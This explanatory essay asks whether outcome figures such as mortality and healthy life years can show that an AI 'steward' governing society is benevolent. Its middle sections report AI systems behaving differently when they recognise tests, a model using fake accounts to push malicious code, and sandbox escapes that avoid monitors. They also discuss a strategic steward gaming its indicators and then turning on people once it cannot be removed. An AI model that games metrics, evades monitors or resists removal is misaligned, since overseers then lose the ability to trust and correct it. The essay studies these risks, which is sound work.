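# Outcome indicators as evidence of benevolent AI stewardship

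## What is an AI steward, and why judge one by its results?

An AI steward is an AI system, or a group of them, that holds lasting authority over major decisions of a society or of humanity. No such steward exists yet. A handover is the deliberate transfer of that authority from people to AI. Those who would accept a handover usually require the AI to be benevolent, which means that it cares how people fare and acts accordingly. Benevolence is hard to check, but one way would be to track how people fare under the steward's rule, using the kind of figures that people already use to judge governments. An outcome indicator is a figure of this kind, such as a death rate, that measures a result in the world and is used to judge how well a steward governs.

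Unlike ordinary automation, an AI steward makes ongoing decisions about matters such as how a country spends its taxes or polices its streets. An AI already has some decision-making power in any coding session, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism*, but the user can stop the session and take the job back.

### The handover debate of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay *Against Against Handover*. Alexander treats the state as a service provider. On that view, if machines come to serve people better than officials do, people may automate the state as they would any other provider. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a distinction that Alexander draws between two camps. Successionists want AI to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense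 of human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects that. Handoverists put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. ("Aligned" here means that the AI's goals agree with human interests.)

Alexander sketches five versions of such a world, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) reads him as favouring the last. In the passage she quotes, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

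The proposal depends on that middle step, and Teslo's sharpest objection is that it is unclear how anyone could ever determine that an AI is benevolent. She makes this point only in a parenthesis and spends more of her essay on what people would lose even if someone could. They would be kept in comfort but would no longer direct their civilisation, and she cannot see what democracy would mean there or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found the idea common among people who build AI. One of them told her that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, and that it was still better than everyone dying. She estimates, as Parekh reports, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version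 of the view, and a higher share of core staff inside them. The estimate is a newcomer's impression from conversations, not a survey result, and it combines people who welcome a handover with people who have merely given up on avoiding one.

On 25 November, Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding this view the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also complained that the reporting had confused an AI that governs a society with an AI that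 completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug.

Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI are ‘absurd’* (2026) reported it alongside his remark in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and a prediction from late 2024 that AI systems would be the leaders and would give humans orders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, cited an old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, however, looked for evidence against the denial,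 found little beyond a slide from 2023, and concluded that the denial matches Amodei's public record.

The principle Amodei stated limits what any indicator could prove, whatever he privately hopes for. If no gain in efficiency or security can make up for the loss of self-determination, then excellent results might show that a steward is competent, perhaps even kind, but it would still have no right to rule.

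Other company heads publicly took the same side. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that nobody should be comfortable with one. Mowshowitz grants that handover is deeply unwanted but asks what these leaders would do instead. Mowshowitz thinks the proposed alternatives either involve something worse or would fail. For instance, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes to keep people in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI, but this requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak knows no good way to set one. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right and companies build it anyway, people who never wanted an AI steward may end up with one, and they will need a way to judge it as much as its supporters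 do.

### Why results look like a fair test

If a society keeps open records of births, deaths and court cases, the steward's critics and admirers can judge its results from the same records. They also don't need access to the AI's inner workings, which is a large advantage if nobody can follow those workings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI-run administration's decisions may be too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may depend on yet more AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a time when people no longer understand finance, politics or science, but even then they could find out whether more of their children survived than before.

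People already judge human governments by their results. Voters remove them over prices and jobs without reading cabinet minutes, and they credit a minister who halves road deaths even if they have no idea what the minister was thinking. A defender of handover can fairly ask why a machine should meet a stricter standard. That question is hard to answer for anyone who accepts Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider, since people judge providers by their service.

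There is a difference between the two cases, however. Human governments have always needed the people they govern.

### A well-run state whose citizens have lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has produced many of the benefits that people credit to good constitutions. States have needed citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and have relied on officials who can stall or refuse orders. This gave rulers a reason to educate the population and, over time, to concede political rights. Elections and public consultation give citizens explicit control, but the implicit pressure from the state's dependence on them may matter more. That pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The economy also depends on people. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up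 around 70 percent, so people's work and wants drive most of what the economy does.

When a human government produces a healthy and educated population, the figures suggest that its rulers depended on the people they governed. With AI, the same figures might no longer suggest this. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, taxes on their profits can fund the state, and other AI systems can staff its offices and police.

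Kulveit and colleagues say that the resulting state might appear benevolent. In their description, crime is lower, petty corruption has shrunk, tax revenue is up and public services run more efficiently. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is, and citizens find the reasons for decisions too intricate to criticise. Oversight boards still meet but don't control much of what the systems do. Protest becomes less effective, partly because the state no longer needs anyone's cooperation and partly because its security systems can predict unrest and stop it early.

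That last detail is the biggest problem for a test by results, because the power to foresee and prevent crime is also the power to foresee and prevent a revolt. The same power that causes the citizens' loss also improves the crime rate, which doesn't count that loss.

Kulveit and colleagues call this condition relative disempowerment. People keep or increase what they have in absolute terms, but their share of influence over events shrinks. They might live well on capital income, redistribution or a basic income while their labour's share of GDP falls towards zero and AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to produce. Kulveit and colleagues' cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have better tools than ever before for making and spreading traditional art but remain marginal within modern states.

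Absolute disempowerment is the more extreme condition, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms even though their society is still nominally rich. AI firms might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable, even as entertainment stays cheap. Laws might become impossible to follow without AI, and the state might treat human input as a source of error or a security risk.

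Health statistics would eventually show absolute disempowerment, because people who cannot afford food or heating fall ill, but relative disempowerment could occur even while those statistics were the best in history.

The scenario is an argument from incentives, and its nearest real case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on its taxpayers. Citizens of such states tend to engage less in politics, and the rulers can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. But rentier states still staff their ministries and armies with people, so they show at most the early part of the mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a drift that nobody decides on and that requires no single AI to seek power, whereas supporters of a deliberate handover assume an AI that would look after people without needing anything from them. The paper does not show that such an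 AI is impossible. But under human rule, good figures have been a fairly safe sign that citizens still have some influence over those who govern them, and the paper undercuts that inference for AI rule.

A supporter of handover might ask why people need influence if the services are good and stay good. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in the economy, people would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of their own choosing even if their quality of life did not fall, and they count this as an enormous loss of human potential. They are less critical of relative disempowerment in culture, which they write is not obviously bad in itself, though it leaves people less able to correct a bad turn. Influence can therefore be valued in its own right, as Amodei and Teslo value self-determination, or as insurance against having trusted the wrong steward. On either view, a set of indicators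 should cover people's influence as well as the services they receive.

### What people use an indicator for

Suppose that in the ten years after a handover to an AI steward, a country's infant mortality falls from six deaths per thousand births to three. People could use that figure in three ways.

They could use it to describe conditions. More infants are surviving, regardless of who or what caused the change. This description requires little more than honest counting and a consistent definition of infant death.

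If infant mortality falls under an AI steward, the fall might have happened anyway, through medicines already on their way. Judging the steward by it therefore requires a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the steward. It also requires some reason to think that success with infants is a sign of good government in general.

Or the steward could treat the figure as a target and choose policies by their expected effect on it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A steward could achieve a low infant death rate by saving infants, or by having hospitals record early deaths as stillbirths.

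In practice, one use leads to another. A statistical office publishes the rate as a description, and newspapers and legislators then use it to judge the steward. A steward that can predict how people will judge it, and that aims to keep its authority, then has a reason to choose actions for their effect on the rate, even though nobody set the rate as a goal. An indicator that describes a country very well can therefore be nearly worthless for judging a capable AI with access to the same statistics.

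The main candidates fall into four families. Health indicators count deaths avoided and years lived in good health. Capability indicators use the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a capability, which is something a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting is able to eat more. Freedom indicators cover civil liberties, the treatment of dissent, and contestation, which is people's practical power to challenge, reverse or replace the steward's decisions or the steward itself. These indicators should be the most likely to detect relative disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures of human influence for this purpose. Preserved-option indicators track the futures that people could still bring about, including one in which they end the steward's rule.

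Each family of indicators has a purpose, which is the good its figures should track. The figures are often only proxies, which stand in for a good that nobody can measure directly. Satisfaction surveys are not among the four families, because a steward that influences what people read, hear and expect could shape their answers.

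## How much can a good record tell us about the steward's intentions?

If a country's infant mortality halves under an AI steward, how much its people learn about the steward's motives depends on how probable the same fall would have been under a steward with different motives. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the old odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however good the result.

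The most troubling alternative to a benevolent steward is a strategic one, which produces good indicators because people judge it by them, not because it cares about what they are meant to measure. It may want lasting authority for some aim of its own.

### A worked example

Suppose that before the handover, people think three kinds of steward are equally likely: benevolent and competent, benevolent but incompetent, and strategic and competent. Ten years later, the record is good. Even a benevolent and competent steward could face a terrible pandemic, so its chance of a good record is slightly below 1. These probabilities are only illustrative.

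| Kind of steward | Probability before | Chance of a good record | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent and able | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 46% |
| Benevolent but unable | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 10% |
| Strategic | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 44% |

Each figure in the last column is the product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.683.

The good record is strong evidence of ability, because it is almost five times as likely under a benevolent steward that governs well as under one that governs badly. But it barely helps distinguish a benevolent, able steward from a strategic one, since they have a 0.95 and 0.90 chance of producing it, a ratio of about 1.06. The probability that the steward is benevolent even falls, from 67 to 56 percent, because the record makes a benevolent steward that governs badly much less likely. That fall depends on which kinds of steward people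 consider. If they add a strategic steward that governs badly, also with a 0.20 chance of a good record, and give all four kinds equal probability, the probability of benevolence rises from 50 to 51 percent.

These results depend heavily on the 0.90 chance that a strategic steward would produce a good record. Someone who expects strategic stewards to slip up or lose patience might put that chance at 0.50. Given the same record, the probability that the steward is strategic would then be 30 percent, and the probability that it is benevolent and able would be 58 percent. People may disagree about how reassuring a good record is because they estimate this chance differently.

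An indicator better distinguishes a benevolent steward from a strategic one if satisfying it would require the strategic steward to give up something it wants. Suppose people vote to take the police away from the steward, and it complies. A benevolent steward might do so with probability 0.90, and a strategic one, which wants the police for its own ends, with probability 0.30. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise a 50 percent probability of benevolence to 75 percent. But if the steward could easily take the police back later, a strategic one would lose little by complying and might do so with probability 0.80. The probability of benevolence would then rise only to 53 percent.

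### Ten good years are not ten independent tests

A defender of the steward could object that ten years contain ten results, and that even weak evidence adds up. If each year independently had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, the ten ratios would multiply to about 1.7 and move even odds to a probability of 63 percent. With a ratio of 3, ten independent years would move even odds to 59,049 to one.

But the years are not independent if a single policy produced them all. For the second year, the relevant figure is the probability that a steward of each kind will have another good year after a good first one. A strategic steward that has decided to govern well for as long as people can remove it will almost certainly do so again, and so will a benevolent and able one. The likelihood ratio for each later year is therefore close to 1, and the nine later years add almost nothing about motive. They do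 add evidence of ability, because each year brings new problems, such as droughts or bank failures. A later year is evidence about motive only if the steward's incentives were different, for example because it could have seized power unnoticed and didn't.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this in which the ratio is exactly 1. The theorem assumes that evaluators see an AI's behaviour in only a finite set of situations and that the AI can respond to clues about whether it is under evaluation. It also assumes two possible sets of aims that produce the same behaviour wherever the evaluators look but different behaviour elsewhere. No test of behaviour can then tell those aims apart, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. This result depends mostly on assuming that such a pair of aims exists, so the theorem does not show that such pairs are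 common.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 evaluation layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One version of the agent always avoids lava, while another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it sees few. The evaluators cannot tell these two apart, or distinguish either from a third version that has no hidden aim but relies on the guardrails to find its way and blunders without them. A steward could likewise fail after an excellent decade without having schemed.

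### The treacherous turn

The classic argument that a dangerous AI may have an excellent record comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless vehicles and military robots cause less accidental harm as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. The results improve as the AI gets smarter, so the researchers let it out, and disaster follows.

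Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, begins without warning to pursue its own values. The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* explains the change through incentives. An agent below a certain level of power gains more from trade than from force and has to avoid being shut down. Once it passes that level, it can take what it wants and resist its operators, so its behavior can change even if its aims stay the same.

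A good record can mislead even if the AI has no plan to deceive anyone at the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, which delights the sponsor. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its early helpfulness was sincere, so a search for deception in those years would have found nothing. The worked example leaves out this kind of steward, which sincerely pursues a goal that is good for people only while its options are limited.

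Bostrom's AI is waiting to leave a laboratory, whereas a steward already governs. While people can still remove it, a strategic steward has a reason to please them. If nobody could remove it and it knew this, another decade of good government would be much stronger evidence of benevolence, because a strategic steward would have little further use for good figures. But people would then get their best evidence when they could no longer act on it. That evidence would be weaker if the steward suspected that people could still remove it and were testing it.

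### Do AI models know when people are testing them?

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

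Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two Claude models. When researchers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats the awareness a model expresses as a lower bound on its actual awareness.

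Recognition doesn't always change behaviour, and when it does, the change can go either way:

- A line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports. The previous version hardly responded, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.
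- All six models that Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed its success rate substantially, upwards if the description was correct and downwards if it was wrong.
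- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that models misbehaved more when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed their awareness of being tested. The paper's title suggests an opposite distortion, in which models act out misalignment to please the researchers.

Hsu and Arnesen's result matters most for a steward, because a government that publishes its indicators tells the steward exactly what it measures.

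Researchers already disagree over how to interpret good behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Analysis of models' internal states has not settled such questions. Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,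 2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

None of this shows that any current model has a long-term plan of its own. A benevolent steward of equal ability would recognise the same tests, so recognition alone has a likelihood ratio near 1. But the ability to recognise tests makes the 0.90 in the worked example more plausible, because a strategic steward would probably know when its judges cared about good behaviour.

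Unlike a model in a laboratory, a steward would also be judged continuously on how it actually governs. This comes close to a case described by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. If a model meets the same tasks in testing and in real use, it will suspect a test equally often in both, so the test remains a fair sample of what it does. But a steward's incentives would still change if people lost the power to dismiss it, and it would almost certainly notice that loss. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage of safety research in four models, but they caution that a model might sabotage only when highly confident of not being caught.

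### Would motive matter if the results stayed good?

One reply is that people need not worry about the steward's motives if the results stay good forever. A surgeon who cares only about fees can still cure a patient. If the good results included everything people value, such as influence over their own future, people would have little to complain about.

But any real record covers a limited period, perhaps ten or fifty years, and people care about motive because it helps them predict what happens afterward. Suppose a strategic steward has a 2 percent chance each year of reaching the point where it no longer needs anyone's approval, and that it then turns on people. It would have an 82 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, but a 64 percent chance of having turned on people by the end of the fiftieth. If the harm were irreversible, learning the steward's motive then would be no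 use.

A patient can change surgeons, so a surgeon's motives matter less. A steward's motives likewise matter less if people can replace it as soon as the results worsen. The comparison with surgery therefore applies much better to a revocable handover than to a permanent one.

### Could a strategic steward afford decades of good behaviour?

A stronger reply is that a strategic steward would have to run good hospitals, courts and schools for decades to keep up appearances, and a single slip could expose it. By the time it was free to do as it liked, it might have given up more than it could gain. If so, 0.90 is far too high.

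How much a good record tells us about a steward's intentions depends partly on how patient the steward is. Suppose it behaves well only to get something it wants later. If it values each year 10 percent less than the year before, a prize fifty years away is worth about half a percent of the same prize today, so it has little reason to wait. If it doesn't discount the future and wants something that would last a million years, it loses only 0.005 percent of the total by waiting fifty years. A good record is therefore good evidence against bad intentions if the steward is impatient, but almost no evidence if it is patient.

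The difficulty of deception also depends on what the steward has to fake. A human impostor has to keep a false story consistent, but a strategic steward that really does run good hospitals can tell the truth about them and has to hide only its aims and preparations. UK AISI's results give the reply some support here. In a simulated sandbox, monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and models still struggled to keep specified content out of their written reasoning when it ran to tens of thousands of words.

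But concealment is getting easier. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor had access only to actions, the developer's safeguards were off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

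People could make it harder for the steward to fake good intentions by checking many areas of life, including some it did not expect them to check. They would also need to keep the power to dismiss the steward. Otherwise, it could stop pretending as soon as its position was secure, however hard the pretence had been to keep up.

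## What do mortality and healthy life years show, and what do they miss?

Survival is the obvious first check on how a steward governs, because almost everyone wants to live, whatever else they want, and a death is a definite event that families notice and officials can count. Sen (1998), in *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*, defends judging an economy by its death rates because people value life in itself and need to be alive to do anything else they value. Death rates also reflect many other conditions, including food, medical care, basic education and the orderliness of cities.

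Sen's best example comes from England and Wales in the first half of the twentieth century. Life expectancy rose by between one and four years in most decades, but by more than six in each of the two decades that included a world war. During the Second World War, average food supply per person fell, but rationing shared food out more evenly and more people received medical care. Nobody could have guessed these gains in life expectancy from national income. Sen likewise criticises explaining famines by average food per person, since a country can have enough food on average while some people have no means of getting any.

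This is a real advantage for judging a steward, because death rates could reveal absolute disempowerment even while national income soared.

### Famine and ordinary mortality in India and China

Death rates can support opposite verdicts on the same two governments. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and the economist Jean Drèze compared India with China. They cite estimates that China's famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people. India has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947, so it has the better record on famine deaths.

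In ordinary years, however, about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died, compared with 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. In India's 1986 population of 781 million, that difference amounts to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Over eight years, that adds up to about 31 million, more than the highest estimate for the famine.

Drèze and Sen explain both halves of the comparison politically. A famine is easy to photograph, and India's newspapers and opposition parties could embarrass a government that allowed one. Deaths from chronic hunger and untreated diarrhoea drew less attention and did Indian politicians little political damage. China's government did far more about everyday health, but in 1958 no newspaper could contradict the local officials who were exaggerating their harvests. At the worst point, the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

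An AI steward might measure harvests by satellite and so avoid that mistake. But someone who looked only at China's death rates from 1965 to 1985 would have seen one of the best records of any poor country and learned nothing about how its system of government had failed a few years earlier.

### From deaths to healthy years

A country's crude death rate depends on how old its population is, so a country with excellent hospitals can have a high rate if it has many pensioners. Life expectancy at birth removes this effect. Statisticians take the death rates at each age in a given year and apply them to an imaginary group of newborns for their whole lives. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases* that the share still alive at a given age is the product of the chances of surviving every earlier age. Life expectancy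 therefore summarizes one year's death rates and does not forecast how long babies born that year will live. If a good steward advanced medicine, those babies would probably live longer than the figure.

Healthy life expectancy also takes account of illness. The usual method, which Daniel Sullivan published in 1971, multiplies the years that the imaginary group lives at each age by the share of health that people of that age really have. Suppose that 100 newborns would together live 4,800 years before the age of 50 and 2,600 years after it. Their life expectancy is 7,400 ÷ 100, or 74 years. If illness takes away 5 percent of health before 50 and 30 percent after it, the healthy years are

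4,800 × 0.95 + 2,600 × 0.70 = 6,380,

and healthy life expectancy is 63.8 years.

Sullivan's original version sorted people into the healthy and the disabled. The Global Burden of Disease study, a research programme that covers 204 countries and territories, gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). It also uses these weights to calculate disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which count healthy years lost to illness and early death. Suppose someone lives for 20 years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies at an age when people in very good circumstances could expect 18 more years. The total is 20 × 0.2 + 18 = 22 DALYs.

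Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) count years lived, weighted by health, so more is better. Twenty years lived with a condition that has a quality weight of 0.8 are worth 16 QALYs. Health economists use QALYs mainly to compare treatments. They often get the weights by asking people how much life they would give up to be well. If someone finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with the condition, its weight is 0.8.

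The disability weights come largely from surveys that Joshua Salomon and colleagues published in 2012. About 30,000 people, interviewed in five countries or answering online, read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. Some also compared the value of preventing illness with the value of preventing deaths, and their answers were used to place the weights on a scale from 0 to 1. Because respondents mainly judged who was healthier, not whose life was going better, any total built on their answers is limited in what it can include.

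### Where the world stands

Hay and colleagues estimate that global life expectancy rose from 64.6 years in 1990 to 73.8 in 2023, while healthy life expectancy rose from 55.9 to 63.1. The World Health Organization's (WHO) estimates for 2023 are slightly lower, at 73.3 and 62.8 years, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Healthy life expectancy was still 0.4 years below its level in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

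Estimates of life expectancy are more reliable than estimates of healthy life expectancy. Hay and colleagues' uncertainty range for global life expectancy in 2023 is 73.6 to 74.1 years. Their range for healthy life expectancy is much wider, 60.2 to 65.6 years, because researchers also have to estimate how many people have each condition and how bad it is. If a steward announced that it had added one healthy year to the average life, people would need to know whether the data and severity weights had stayed the same.

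Some related figures can also get worse as health care improves. The difference between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy, which Hay and colleagues call the morbidity gap, grew from 8.8 to 10.7 years between 1990 and 2023. It probably grew in 203 of the 204 countries and territories, and it is widest in the most developed ones. People who would once have died now live with back pain, depression or hearing loss. The gap narrowed slightly in 2021, when the pandemic was killing large numbers of people, and a steward told to narrow it could do so by letting sick people die.

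Totals can mislead in a similar way. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, up from 2.64 billion in 2010. The total rose because the population grew and aged, while the age-adjusted rate per person fell by 12.6 percent. A total can also fall because there are fewer people, and it would be zero if there were none.

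Death records are also less complete than the case for using them suggests. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that only about 12 million of an estimated 61 million deaths in 2023 have meaningful information on their cause. Between 2020 and 2023, governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19, but WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died than expected from earlier trends. Some of the difference came from disrupted hospitals, and much of it from deaths that nobody had recorded as COVID-19. The total number of deaths is a safer indicator than deaths by cause, because a steward that kept the registers could easily change the stated cause of a death but would have to silence a family to hide the death itself.

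### Loss of liberty is not a health state

Suppose a steward bans private driving, alcohol, motorcycles and mountain climbing. It also puts sensors in every home to detect falls and heart attacks, and requires people to get permission to travel. Road crashes alone kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so these rules would save many lives and raise healthy life expectancy. Healthy life expectancy would not count the surveillance or the travel restrictions as a loss, because no disability weight exists for being watched or kept at home.

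American prisons show how death rates can mislead. Christopher Mumola of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared deaths in state prisons between 2001 and 2004 with deaths among US residents of similar ages. Black prisoners died at a rate 57 percent below that of Black residents. Prisoners get meals and some medical care, and they are kept away from dangers such as car crashes. The gap reflects the dangers of life outside as much as conditions in prison, and prisons sometimes release people who are about to die, which lowers the prison death rate. Still, someone who had only the death rates might conclude that these prisoners were better off in prison.

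Nazrul Islam and colleagues (2021) found that life expectancy fell in most of the 37 countries they studied in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but rose in New Zealand, which had closed its border and ordered people to stay at home. Many New Zealanders thought the restrictions were well worth it. They may have been right, but the rise in life expectancy can't show that, because it doesn't measure what people gave up under the restrictions.

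Confinement often makes people ill, and healthy life years would then reflect some of the harm. In the Global Burden of Disease study, moderate depression has a disability weight of about 0.4. If a steward's rules left a fifth of the population moderately depressed, they would remove about 8 percent of all healthy years, probably more than the bans could save. Healthy life expectancy would therefore fall under a steward that kept people in misery, but not under one that made the confinement comfortable, or that kept the rules and treated the depression with drugs.

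Some liberties protect health. India's free press, for example, did so by making famine politically dangerous. But a steward that prevented famine without a free press would score the same on mortality and healthy life years as a government that needed a free press to prevent it.

### Who is born, and who counts as born

Life expectancy and infant mortality cover only babies born alive, so anything that changes which pregnancies end in a live birth can change the figures without helping any baby live longer. A steward could screen embryos for disease, or discourage people with a high risk of having a sick child from conceiving, and average lifespans would rise because different people had been born. Parents may have good reasons to want screening, but the figures improve by the same amount whether they chose it freely or gave in to pressure.

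The line between a stillbirth and a very early death also leaves room for judgement. *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* examined about 8,000 such cases between 1995 and 2000 at 31 hospitals in one US state. One group of hospitals classified 78 percent of them as fetal deaths, and another group classified 52 percent that way. The state's infant mortality was 8.95 per 1,000 live births. It would have been 7.50 if every hospital had followed the first group's practice and 10.64 if every hospital had followed the second's. The higher rate is more than 40 percent above the lower one, and a gap that size could arise without anyone deliberately misreporting deaths.

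### Cuba's infant mortality

Cuba shows what can happen when a government cares a great deal about its infant mortality rate. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports a rate of 4.0 deaths per 1,000 live births, the lowest in Latin America and lower than in many rich countries. Admirers of the 1959 revolution regard this as one of its greatest achievements. Black Agenda Report, a left-wing American outlet, quotes a Cuban doctor who credits prenatal care for a fall from 59 infant deaths per 1,000 births to zero. The zero can only describe a small area, where a year without an infant death is partly luck, but regular prenatal care is a plausible way to save babies.

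Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018), in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, argue that Cuba's official figures overstate its success in health. Cuban doctors face penalties if they miss targets for health outcomes. If a baby dies an hour after birth, the doctor can keep the death out of the infant mortality rate by recording it as a late fetal death.

Their main evidence comes from Roberto Gonzalez (2015), who compared late fetal deaths with deaths in the first week of life. The two share many causes, so the ratio between them usually stays within a certain range. Berdine and colleagues report that Gonzalez found between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for each first-week death in other countries with data, and about six in Cuba. *Measuring stillbirth and perinatal mortality rates through household surveys*, which is unrelated to the Cuban dispute, treats a ratio of 2.4 or more as improbable.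 That threshold is for checking household surveys, not hospital records, but Cuba's ratio is far above it.

The correction reclassifies some recorded fetal deaths as neonatal deaths. Of every seven deaths around birth, Cuba recorded six as fetal and one as neonatal. If the true ratio of fetal to neonatal deaths were 3.03, about 1.7 of the seven would be neonatal, and if it were 1.04, about 3.4 would be. The true number of first-week deaths would therefore be 1.7 to 3.4 times the official number. For 2004, this raises infant mortality from the official 5.79 per 1,000 to between 7.45 and 11.16, but lowers men's life expectancy by only 0.22 to 0.55 years.

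The calculation assumes that misreporting explains all of the excess in Cuba's ratio. Good newborn care would also raise the ratio, because it prevents early deaths but not stillbirths, so part of the excess could reflect good care. But an excess this large is hard to explain by good care alone, especially when doctors had an obvious reason to misreport.

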